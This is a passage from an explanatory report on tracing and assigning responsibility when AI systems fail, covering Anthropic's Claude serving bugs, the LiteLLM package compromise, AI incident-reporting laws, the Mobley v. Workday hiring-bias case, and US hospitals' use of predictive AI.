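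The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Claude might put a Thai word in the middle of an English answer or make an obvious syntax error in code.

The third fault also affected TPUs, and engineers found it the hardest to pin down. Claude picks each token at random from among the most likely candidates. Anthropic's software found these with a fast approximate method, which under certain conditions dropped the most likely one. Suppose Claude is completing "the patient is allergic to", and gives "penicillin" a probability of 90%, "latex" 6% and "pollen" 4%. If "penicillin" is dropped, Claude will write "latex" 60% of the time and "pollen" the other 40%. In December 2024, engineers had noticed top candidates disappearing and added a workaround. They removed it in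 August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | First fix 4 September, complete by 16 September |
| Nonsense tokens | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Lost tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

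The misrouting lasted 30 days before the first fix and 42 days before Anthropic finished installing it. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, waited two more days for the fix.

Those customers were much less affected, however. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The peak on Anthropic's own service was nearly 90 times Bedrock's. Anthropic found that the other two faults didn't reach the resellers, and the postmortem gives no percentages for those faults.

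Some users were also affected much more than the averages suggest. About 30% of Claude Code users during the misrouting had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. Suppose two programmers each had a separate conversation of 50 messages while 16% of requests were being misrouted. If every message had been routed separately, each programmer would have had about eight misrouted messages. With sticky routing, one could have had nearly 50 and the other none, and they would have disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

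### Why the search took weeks

Complaints began in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual ones. It started investigating in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change, because Anthropic had no clear way to match online reports with its recent changes.

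Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before a change, has engineers spot-check the results, and releases the change to a small group first. One reason the evaluations missed the problem is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that looks only at the final answer can miss the error. The lost-token fault also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

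Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the search, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. Most deployers would want such rules despite the delay. A hospital, for example, would object if a model provider's engineers could browse its patients' charts whenever they suspected a fault.

The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made them look like random deterioration. Anthropic had also underestimated how much could go wrong outside the model. In April 2024, its employee Jason Clinton responded to similar complaints by explaining that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024). Sixteen months later, the lost tokens showed that responses could get worse even with an unchanged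 file, because the software choosing words from the model's output could be faulty.

### What each company could see and do

Engineers usually divide the response to an incident into steps: noticing it, finding the cause, containing the damage, notifying others, fixing the fault and reviewing what happened. During the misrouting, the companies in a typical chain could do very different things at each step. In the chain described here, the vendor buys access to Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic.

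| Step | Anthropic | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Complaints from many customers; its tests missed the fault | Complaints from its own customers, and any tests it runs | Poor answers in its own work |
| Locate | Can compare servers and recent changes | Can rule out its own prompt and software | Can rule out its own instructions |
| Contain | Can redirect requests or undo a change | Can switch to another model or reseller | Can switch the feature off or check answers by hand |
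| Notify | Knows its direct customers | Knows its own customers, but first has to hear from Anthropic | Knows the people affected by its work |
| Repair | Can correct the routing | Can rerun doubtful requests if it kept them | Can recheck finished work |
| Review | Has the server records | Has its requests and the answers | Has the finished work and its consequences |

The companies closest to the harm were the least able to find its cause. A vendor could have avoided nearly all the misrouting by moving to Vertex AI, but had no reason to think so until Anthropic published its comparison of the platforms.

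Anthropic's notification was slow and incomplete. On 9 September, the company announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a page of public status notices, that it had found and resolved two issues. It described the first only as a bug affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September. It said it had rolled out a fix, but its postmortem later gave 16 September as the date it finished doing so on its own service. The notice didn't mention the nonsense tokens, which Anthropic had stopped a week earlier, and it listed only Anthropic's own services as affected, not the two resellers. Anthropic published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

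Even then, the postmortem gave customers no way to look up which requests had been misrouted. A vendor sending 10,000 Sonnet 4 requests a day would have had about 80 misrouted daily at the initial rate of 0.8%, or about 1,900 by 29 August. Many of those answers were probably fine, but a cautious vendor would have had to recheck all 240,000 requests sent in that period.

### A changed model, a changed prompt, changed data or chance

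Suppose the hospital checks 50 patient summaries a week, and on average 4% of them omit a drug reaction, so it expects two omissions. One week it finds five. The model might have changed, or the records vendor might have edited its page of instructions. An outside clinic might have started sending letters as scanned images that the vendor's search can't read. Or nothing might have changed, since about one week in 20 will have five or more omissions by chance.

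A real fault can also go unnoticed within this variation. If 16% of summaries were misrouted, as in the worst single hour, and those summaries missed 10% of reactions, the overall miss rate would rise from 4% to about 5%. The hospital would then expect two and a half misses a week instead of two.

The hospital could rule out changed data and chance by running repeated tests on the same fictional charts, but it couldn't tell whether the problem came from the vendor, the host or the model. The vendor can rule out its own instructions and software in the same way, but then it has to ask the host or the provider.

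Even a provider can find this difficult. In the spring of 2026 programmers again complained that Claude had got worse. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models:

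- On 4 March it lowered the default setting for how long Claude reasons before answering. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning during some long sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. It removed this on 20 April.

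The third change resembles the hospital's request for summaries that fit on one screen. The change had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic's engineers didn't detect a problem until they removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

Companies that used the same models through the API were unaffected, which suggests a check for anyone with access to both. If the product gets worse while the same model still performs well through the API, the fault is probably in the product. This check would have misled people in September 2025, because the faults were in the API itself. The hospital also doesn't have enough access to run it.

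Some customers didn't believe either explanation was complete. In a post quoted by Fortune, one user told Anthropic that they appreciated the postmortem but didn't trust that all the issues had been resolved. Anthropic insists that it never deliberately degrades its models, and its detailed accounts of embarrassing mistakes make this more believable, but customers can't check it independently.

### A stolen password in a component many products share

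The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 differed in that attackers caused it and the component involved was a file people could look for. LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program send requests to hundreds of AI models in one format. Programmers often install it without choosing to, because tools for building AI agents depend on it.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to a break-in on 19 March at yet another component, Trivy, which scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's maintainers ran Trivy when preparing releases, and the attackers used it to obtain a credential for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python packages. Their code searched a machine for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services and databases,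 and sent them to the attackers.

FutureSearch, a downstream research company, discovered the attack by accident. According to the security company Integrity360, a bug in the second version's code made it copy itself endlessly, which crashed a FutureSearch machine about an hour after that version appeared. FutureSearch (2026) was the first to report the attack to PyPI. If the attackers had written better code, the discovery might have taken much longer. The public discussion on GitHub was less helpful than it should have been, because hundreds of bots filled it with spam and someone using the owner's account closed it as "not planned".

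According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and further downloads were blocked 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. By then people and automated systems had downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. One company's systems may download a package hundreds of times a day, so this isn't a count of victims. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. The others were protected because they had specified an older one, although the same habit kept faulty copies of Log4j in use for years.

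As a compromise, PyPI suggests having installation tools ignore any release less than a few days old. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions. It would also delay urgent fixes unless programmers exempted them, and it depends on someone else examining new releases in the meantime.

Other companies had to learn about the attack from a notice. On 25 March, a day after the attack, janetteguzman's *LiteLLM* (2026), a page for users of HP's data-science products, passed on LiteLLM's warning. NHS Digital also issued an alert for health organisations in England. Nobody seems to have published how long a typical affected company took to find out. If a vendor's product included LiteLLM, how soon its deployers found out depended on the vendor, since PyPI has no record of which hospitals use which software.

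Once warned, a company needed to know what period to search, but sources disagree on how long the malicious versions were online. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives "about 40 minutes", while PyPI gives two and a half hours. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives times almost three hours apart. A company that checked only the first 40 minutes could have declared a machine safe when it had installed the malicious code at noon. LiteLLM advised people to check everything installed until 16:00 UTC, over five hours after the upload. But a volunteer's script on the same page, for searching a company's GitHub records, stopped by default at 12:44, before PyPI blocked the downloads.

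Despite this confusion, an affected company could get a definite answer, because a one-line command shows which version of LiteLLM a machine has, and build records often show which version it had on 24 March. A vendor had no such command to find out which kind of server had answered its requests to Claude. Repair took more than removing a file. The attackers might already have the passwords, so LiteLLM told affected users to replace every password and key on the machine.

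An undocumented change can also surprise a company in the middle of a chain. In July 2026 LiteLLM's engineers investigated a fault that made some long Claude Code sessions lose their cached text, which the provider stores to avoid processing it again. The answers looked normal, and the fault showed only in the token counts, which LiteLLM wasn't monitoring. The feature involved had never appeared in Claude Code's changelog. Anthropic had documented it as not working on Bedrock, but LiteLLM's engineers found that it did.

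### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

Three sets of rules impose deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. Two of them are American laws, which define a frontier developer as a company that trains models with more than a certain amount of computing.

| Law | Who must report | Time allowed | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident qualifies |
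| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The company that put the system on the market | 15 days at most, or less for deaths and some other cases | When that company or a deployer becomes aware of the incident |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) describes the New York deadline as a marked departure from California's. When the count starts matters as much as the number of days. Claude's requests had been misrouted for more than three weeks before complaints led Anthropic to investigate, and a deadline counted from discovery leaves that time out. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the state's bill counts the 15 days from the incident itself. Counted from 5 August, the deadline would have passed on 20 August,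 before Anthropic knew it had a fault. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) instead counts the days from discovery, which seems more workable.

The firm also says the duty applies only to large developers, whereas the committee's analysis extends it to any developer of a frontier model. The law's reporting section, as published by Counsel Stack, refers simply to "a frontier developer", which fits the broader reading. If an incident presents an imminent threat, the developer must contact law enforcement within 24 hours, according to the California Legislature.

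Most incidents in a chain like the hospital's would never trigger either American reporting deadline. The California law covers events such as a catastrophic risk that comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, or a loss of control over a model that injures someone. A summary that omits one patient's drug reaction is very unlikely to qualify. Based on what Anthropic has published, its 2025 faults wouldn't qualify either. The LiteLLM attack isn't covered because LiteLLM's maintainers don't train frontier models.

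Deployers don't receive the reports either. Developers send them to a state office, and California exempts them from its public records law. The state's emergency office will publish combined, anonymous findings for the governor and legislature once a year, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A report has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same four items for New York. The list doesn't include the model's version or the products that contain it, so a vendor that obtained a report might not learn whether its own product was affected. Members of the public can file reports in both states, so a hospital could report an incident to the state more easily than it could learn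 about one from the state.

The EU's AI Act fits the hospital's problem more closely. Serious harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident under the Act, and the company that put the AI system on the market, often the vendor in these chains, must report it. A deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately tell that company, and then the authorities. If the company has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct the system and inform deployers where applicable.

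These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it isn't obvious that a summary button would be one. The main requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, by up to 16 months for uses such as hiring. Companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A vendor that received a hospital's report would still need the model provider's help to find the cause, and would have to get it within the vendor's own 15-day limit.

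## Mobley v. Workday and who answers for a rejected job application

A person who has already lost out because of an AI system needs a company to sue, because a report to a regulator does nothing for them. *Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known American case about which company that can be. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in a California federal court in February 2023, after employers had turned down more than 100 applications he made through its platform. Nearly four years later, no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against him or anyone else. The judges have so far dealt with whom he can sue, who can join him, and what evidence the plaintiffs can get.

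### The claim and the defence

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Someone who clicks on a job advert on LinkedIn may land on a page that carries the employer's name but runs on Workday's platform, where they create an account and upload a CV. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts Mobley's allegations. He is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. From 2017 on, he applied for more than 100 jobs he considered himself qualified for and got none of them. One was at Hewlett Packard, where the requirements matched the contract work he was already doing for the company. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

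Mobley's surviving claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a hiring practice screens out members of a protected group more often than others without sufficient justification. He doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had no facts suggesting that Workday wanted this result, but he may ask to revive them if he finds evidence.

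The dispute now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch searches past applicants for people a recruiter might want. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises Workday's latest court filings, the two companies trained their features on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

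Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, and that discrimination law is aimed at employers.

### Why a vendor can be an employer's agent

The federal laws Mobley relies on cover employers and employment agencies, and they define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. His first complaint failed in January 2024 because it didn't support any theory of why those laws applied to Workday. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled on his second complaint that Workday was not an employment agency, since it doesn't find candidates for employers, but that it could be the employers' agent. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditionally an employer's job, and Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated that job to Workday's software.

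Lin limited this idea with two examples. If an employer sorted its applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deleted everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because a spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Nor would the email service that delivers the rejections be an agent. If Mobley is right, Workday's tools are different because they recommend some candidates and reject others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria.

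Lin considered it irrelevant that software did the screening. She cited an older case in which an outside administrator of a retirement plan used mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The court in that case considered what job the employer had handed over and disregarded how the administrator calculated the payments. Lin reasoned that if automation were an excuse, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that calculated lower payments for women.

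She also gave Workday's lawyers a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew. Without agent liability, then, it seems nobody would be liable, and a company could create a problem of many hands on purpose.

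The reasoning is persuasive, but Lin held only that Workday would be an agent if its software does what Mobley says, because at that stage a court has to treat the plaintiff's factual claims as true. Workday waited until the hearing to raise its broadest argument, that these laws never make an agent separately liable. Lin ruled that this was too late and rejected the argument anyway, but a higher court might consider it afresh.

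Her test will also be hard to apply to products that only give scores. If a program ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 380, though the vendor can truthfully say its software never rejects anyone.

California's own law may reach further. Three more applicants have joined Mobley as named plaintiffs. An earlier version of their California claims failed for lack of a link to the state, so they then alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters. On 22 June 2026 Lin let the claims proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were, but Lin held that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in the activities the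 law regulates. A vendor may therefore be liable even where the employer is not, although this ruling too was on what the plaintiffs allege, not on what they have proved.

### From one applicant to more than 15,000

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a lawsuit that people with similar claims can opt in to. She found that Mobley had plausibly shown a common policy affecting all of them, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The law firm Proskauer wrote in *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* that the group was believed to include millions of applicants. More than 15,000 have joined the lawsuit.

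Before applicants could be told about the lawsuit, someone had to find out which employers had used the features. Workday wanted to exclude the HiredScore features because it had bought that company after Mobley sued and because their algorithms were different. On 29 July 2025 Judge Lin included them and ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled them. Workday could omit a customer only if it could "determine definitively" that the customer had received no scores or rankings, according to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025). Lin left the differences between the algorithms for a later stage.

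The case has now reached that later stage, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective. To belong to it, a person must show that one of the features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority "there is no evidence" of this. A list of customers that switched on a feature doesn't show who meets that test, because an employer might have used it for only some jobs. Workday also opposed a request to certify much larger nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

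Workday says the applicants' sworn statements report the same outcomes (rejection or silence) from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This does not show that the features had no effect, since people join a lawsuit about rejections because employers rejected them. Even if the features had doubled the rejection rate for older applicants, the people who joined would still report rejections from both groups of employers. On these figures, though, a rejection through Workday's platform is poor evidence that its AI was involved, because fewer than one in five of the employers had enabled a challenged feature.

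Mobley's experience is also hard to interpret. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests a machine made the decision, but it might have been applying a simple rule the employer wrote, such as rejecting anyone without a certain licence. That would be closer to Lin's spreadsheet. Whether 100 failures in a row are surprising depends on how hard the jobs were to get. If a typical qualified applicant had an independent 1% chance of passing the first stage each time, 100 straight failures would happen 37% of the time. With a 5% chance, they would happen only 0.6% of the time. The employers have the records that would show which figure is closer.

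### Who holds the evidence

To test for disparate impact, a statistician would want each applicant's age or race, the software's score, and what the employer then did. The plaintiffs asked Workday for much of this, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused most of their requests on 29 May 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

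Workday stores the applications, but under its standard contract the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content", as quoted in CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). In a federal lawsuit, a company has to produce only what it possesses or controls. Beeler held that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday controls its customers' data, because it has no legal right to obtain that data on demand. The plaintiffs therefore have to ask the employers, but some of the companies they subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work this out together.

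She also let Workday keep its bias tests confidential. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. Workday didn't waive the privilege by mentioning in a public "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias.

| Evidence | Who has it | Can the plaintiffs get it from Workday? |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and hiring outcomes | Employers own them; Workday stores them | No |
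| Results of bias tests | Workday | No |
| Workday's reports on its own workforce | Workday | Yes |
| List of customers that enabled HiredScore features | Workday | It goes to an administrator |

Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so the workforce reports may show whether it knew of any differences between groups. However, they cover only one employer.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay privileged. One argument for this is that a company that had to hand over every bad result might stop testing. But privilege also lets a vendor advertise its tests while withholding the results from the people it may have harmed, and perhaps from its own customers. An employer could negotiate access to the results before signing the contract, as CDF Labor Law recommends.

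The age-discrimination case has more than 15,000 members, but according to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age by November because the data obtained in the case contained no ages. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday is right, the case still has no statistics on age, though the plaintiffs may see this differently.

With a complete set of applications, ages and scores, the plaintiffs could show that a feature rated older applicants lower, but they could not show which model was responsible unless someone had stored the version with each score. The proposed classes cover six years, during which Workday could have revised its features many times.

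### How fair-looking parts can produce a biased result

Dividing the evidence matters more because a company can't rely on checking only its own part of a hiring system. The parts can interact, as the two prompts did in the invented screening tool. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, give the example of a parser, a program that turns CVs into database entries. It may be unbiased in isolation, yet contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking program and cut-off.

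They give no figures, but it is easy to see how this could happen. Imagine that one vendor's parser records gaps in people's employment, equally accurately for men and women. Another vendor's ranking program scores applicants out of 100 and takes off points for long gaps, whoever has them. Women have more gaps on average, so their average score is 57, compared with 60 for men. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The employer then chooses a pass mark:

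| Pass mark | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 0.90 |
| 70 | 15.9% | 9.7% | 0.61 |

Under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 indicates adverse impact. The same software would meet the guideline at one employer and badly fail it at another, only because the second employer is more selective. The ranking vendor may not know the pass mark, the employer may never have seen the three-point gap, and the parser's maker may know neither.

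Both sides in the Workday case could use this example. Workday argues that a court would have to judge agency job by job because employers make the decisions, and in the example the employer's pass mark determines how badly women fare. The plaintiffs could reply that the three-point gap is present at every employer, whatever the pass mark. Lin accepted in 2024 that Mobley had plausibly alleged "a common component that discriminates" across many employers, and the plaintiffs now have to find that component.

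Sharma and Molamohammadi also claim that no single company would see enough to audit the combined system, even if they all cooperated fully. That claim is too strong, because an auditor with access to all three companies' parts could test the whole system. But each company has reasons to refuse, and few laws require them to grant access.

### The case for holding the deployer responsible

An employer chooses the tool, sets the requirements and benefits from the time it saves. The employer is also the only company a rejected applicant is likely to know about. If an employer can blame the software, it has little reason to check what it buys.

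The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, and its attempts to recover money from them did serious, lasting harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recounts that the authority blamed a poorly understood model and argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument and insisted that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. Connecticut has adopted a similar rule by law. Since October 2026, employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

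Employers often can't inspect the tool, and a small firm has little bargaining power over a vendor with thousands of customers. Holding only employers responsible would also be inefficient. If a ranking program marks down career gaps at 500 employers, applicants might have to sue each of them, while the one company that could correct the program would have no legal reason to. And in Lin's hypothetical, the employers would not have knowingly done anything wrong.

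### The case for holding the vendor responsible

A vendor can fix its software for all its customers at once. It also knows more than any employer about how the software works, and has the money to test it. If a recruitment firm's staff sorted CVs for an employer and rejected older people, few people would think the firm should escape liability because the employer had hired it. Judge Lin saw no reason to treat a software company more leniently for doing the same work.

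But the vendor doesn't control everything that matters. In the pass-mark example, neither vendor chose the pass mark of 70. A vendor may be unable to see the results, since the employer owns the data. A rule that depends on who performs the task could also encourage vendors to describe their products as advice and leave a recruiter to click "reject", without changing how anyone makes decisions.

The court in the Workday case hasn't yet had to decide who is liable when a vendor's software relies on another company's model. Suppose a vendor's screening tool sends each CV to a model it rents from another company, and that company's update causes the bias. The model provider sells a general text service and has never agreed to screen anyone's applicants, so on Lin's reasoning it looks more like the maker of the spreadsheet than like Workday. Agent liability would probably reach the vendor but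 not the provider, even though the provider's update caused the harm. The vendor could then try to recover its losses from the provider, if their contract allowed it.

### The case for dividing responsibility

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Chris Reed and a group of his students, recommends that the organisation using the AI remain primarily responsible, but that regulators also consider what the companies that built and adapted it contributed, knew and could control. In the pass-mark example, the ranking vendor would answer for penalising gaps without checking whom this affected, and the employer for choosing a high pass mark without looking at who failed. The parser's maker, which only recorded facts accurately, would probably answer for very little. This is the fairest division, and it gives each company a reason to fix the part it controls.

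Dividing liability by each company's share of the harm is also the hardest approach to carry out. An applicant who has to prove each share before being compensated will usually get nothing, because the companies hold the evidence and each has an incentive to blame the others. The pass mark and the penalty for gaps also interact, so any split of the damage would rest on a convention such as the Shapley value.

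Reed and his students acknowledge a further problem with counting a company's knowledge toward its responsibility. A company that monitors its AI closely collects evidence against itself, while one that hardly looks can plausibly plead ignorance. To avoid rewarding ignorance, a court would have to ask what each company should have known, as Thompson does in asking whether ignorance was negligent.

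### When nobody can identify the model

Suppose a woman sues two years after an automated rejection. Neither the employer nor the vendor can say which model scored her application, because the vendor has changed models three times since then and kept no record of the dates.

Her claim against the employer is weakened least. If she can show that its hiring process rejected women far more often than men, she may not need to know what was inside the software. Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, normally requires her to identify the specific practice that caused the difference. But if she can show that the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. A missing version record could therefore help her. It is an open question whether courts would accept it as proof that the parts are inseparable, and the employer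 would no doubt argue that it only shows bad record-keeping.

Her claim against the vendor also survives, because the vendor's status as an agent depends on the job it took on, which is screening applicants, whichever model does it. The missing record is a bigger problem when thousands of people sue together, because they have to show that something common to all of them caused the harm. A vendor can reply that the feature used four different models over the period, only one of which may have been biased.

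Responsibility can't be divided strictly by contribution when a model is unidentified, because no expert can test what it contributed. One remedy is to hold the missing record against whichever company should have kept it. American employment law already does something similar. CDF Labor Law warns employers that if they fail to keep data on adverse impact, a claimant or an agency may be able to infer that adverse impact occurred. Extending this rule to vendors would give them a reason to store the model version with each score, which costs very little.

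The most workable arrangement is probably to let the applicant claim compensation from either the employer or the vendor, who then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. If their records are too poor to settle that, they, rather than the applicant, bear the consequences. The main weakness is that a vendor with enough bargaining power can use its contract with the employer to disclaim its share in advance, and a small employer may then pay for a fault it could not see or correct.

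### What European law would change

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk and places most duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider of a hiring tool is normally the vendor, even if another company trained the model inside it.

Under Article 25, another company, including an employer, can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that told a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs could become the provider by changing its purpose, and would then have to document and test a system it can't see inside. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical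 access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. A hiring vendor could use this to insist that a model provider tell it about updates, though the article doesn't specifically mention them.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* summarises Article 26 as requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions, arrange competent human oversight, ensure the quality of the data they put in, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend the system if risks emerge. Most of these are duties to take care, so an employer can comply with them and still reject people unfairly. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using such a system to make or help make decisions about them. Under the Commission's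 proposed postponement, these duties would apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 at the latest.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is about compensation. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Several of its rules suit layered software well:

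- The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either.
- A manufacturer remains liable for a defect that arises from an update under its control, even after the sale.
- If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so.
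- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the defendant can try to prove otherwise.

If a doctor relied on the summary that omitted the hospital patient's rash and gave her amoxicillin, and she had a severe reaction, these rules would let her claim compensation from the records vendor, and perhaps from the model provider as the maker of a component. She would not first have to work out whether the new fine-tune or the vendor's threshold was to blame.

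The Directive's rules would not help Mobley, because they cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files. The preamble explains that discrimination or purely financial loss isn't enough. A rejected applicant in Europe has to use discrimination law, under which the employer must disprove discrimination once the applicant establishes facts that suggest it. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice considered how an applicant could find such facts when it ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had twice turned down without an interview. It held that the company didn't have to tell her whom it had hired, but that a refusal to give her any information could count against it. It is unclear whether a court would treat an employer the same way if the employer honestly didn't know which model had scored the applicant.

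## Hospitals, disclosure rules and records of what ran

An employer can say which model scored an applicant only if somebody recorded it at the time. American hospitals have the same difficulty with their AI tools, although since January 2025 a federal rule has required software vendors to describe some of those tools in writing. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

### Where hospitals get their AI

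In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic records software, up from 66% a year earlier. These figures come from an American Hospital Association survey and were reported by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, the federal agency that runs the certification programme for such software. "Predictive AI" here means software that puts patients into categories or gives them risk scores, such as the chance of being readmitted, so the figures don't cover tools that write text, like the invented hospital's summary button.

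Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 80% got at least some of it from their records vendor. About half also used models from other companies, and half used models they had built themselves. Use of predictive AI differed greatly by vendor, at 90% among the market leader's customers and 50% among other vendors' customers. Only 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in a larger group.

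The 71% figure leaves out hospitals that answered "do not know". ONC received 2,253 responses and based the figure on 2,080 of them. The other 173 hospitals either skipped the question or didn't know, and ONC doesn't separate the two. The share would be about 66% if none of the 173 used predictive AI and 73% if all of them did, ignoring the weights ONC applied to adjust for the half of hospitals that never responded. Leaving them out changes the figure little, but it would be useful to know how many hospitals can't say whether their records software contains AI.

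When ONC asked hospitals using predictive AI about testing, 82% said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% said they had done so for bias, and 79% said they had monitored models after putting them into use. Another 15%, 21% and 18%, respectively, didn't know, which leaves 3% to 5% who said they had not done each kind of check. So when a hospital did not report testing, the usual reason was that the respondent, typically the chief information officer, didn't know whether it had been done.

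Three-quarters of the hospitals also named more than one group as responsible for the testing, and a quarter named four. Two-thirds named a special committee for predictive AI, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff.

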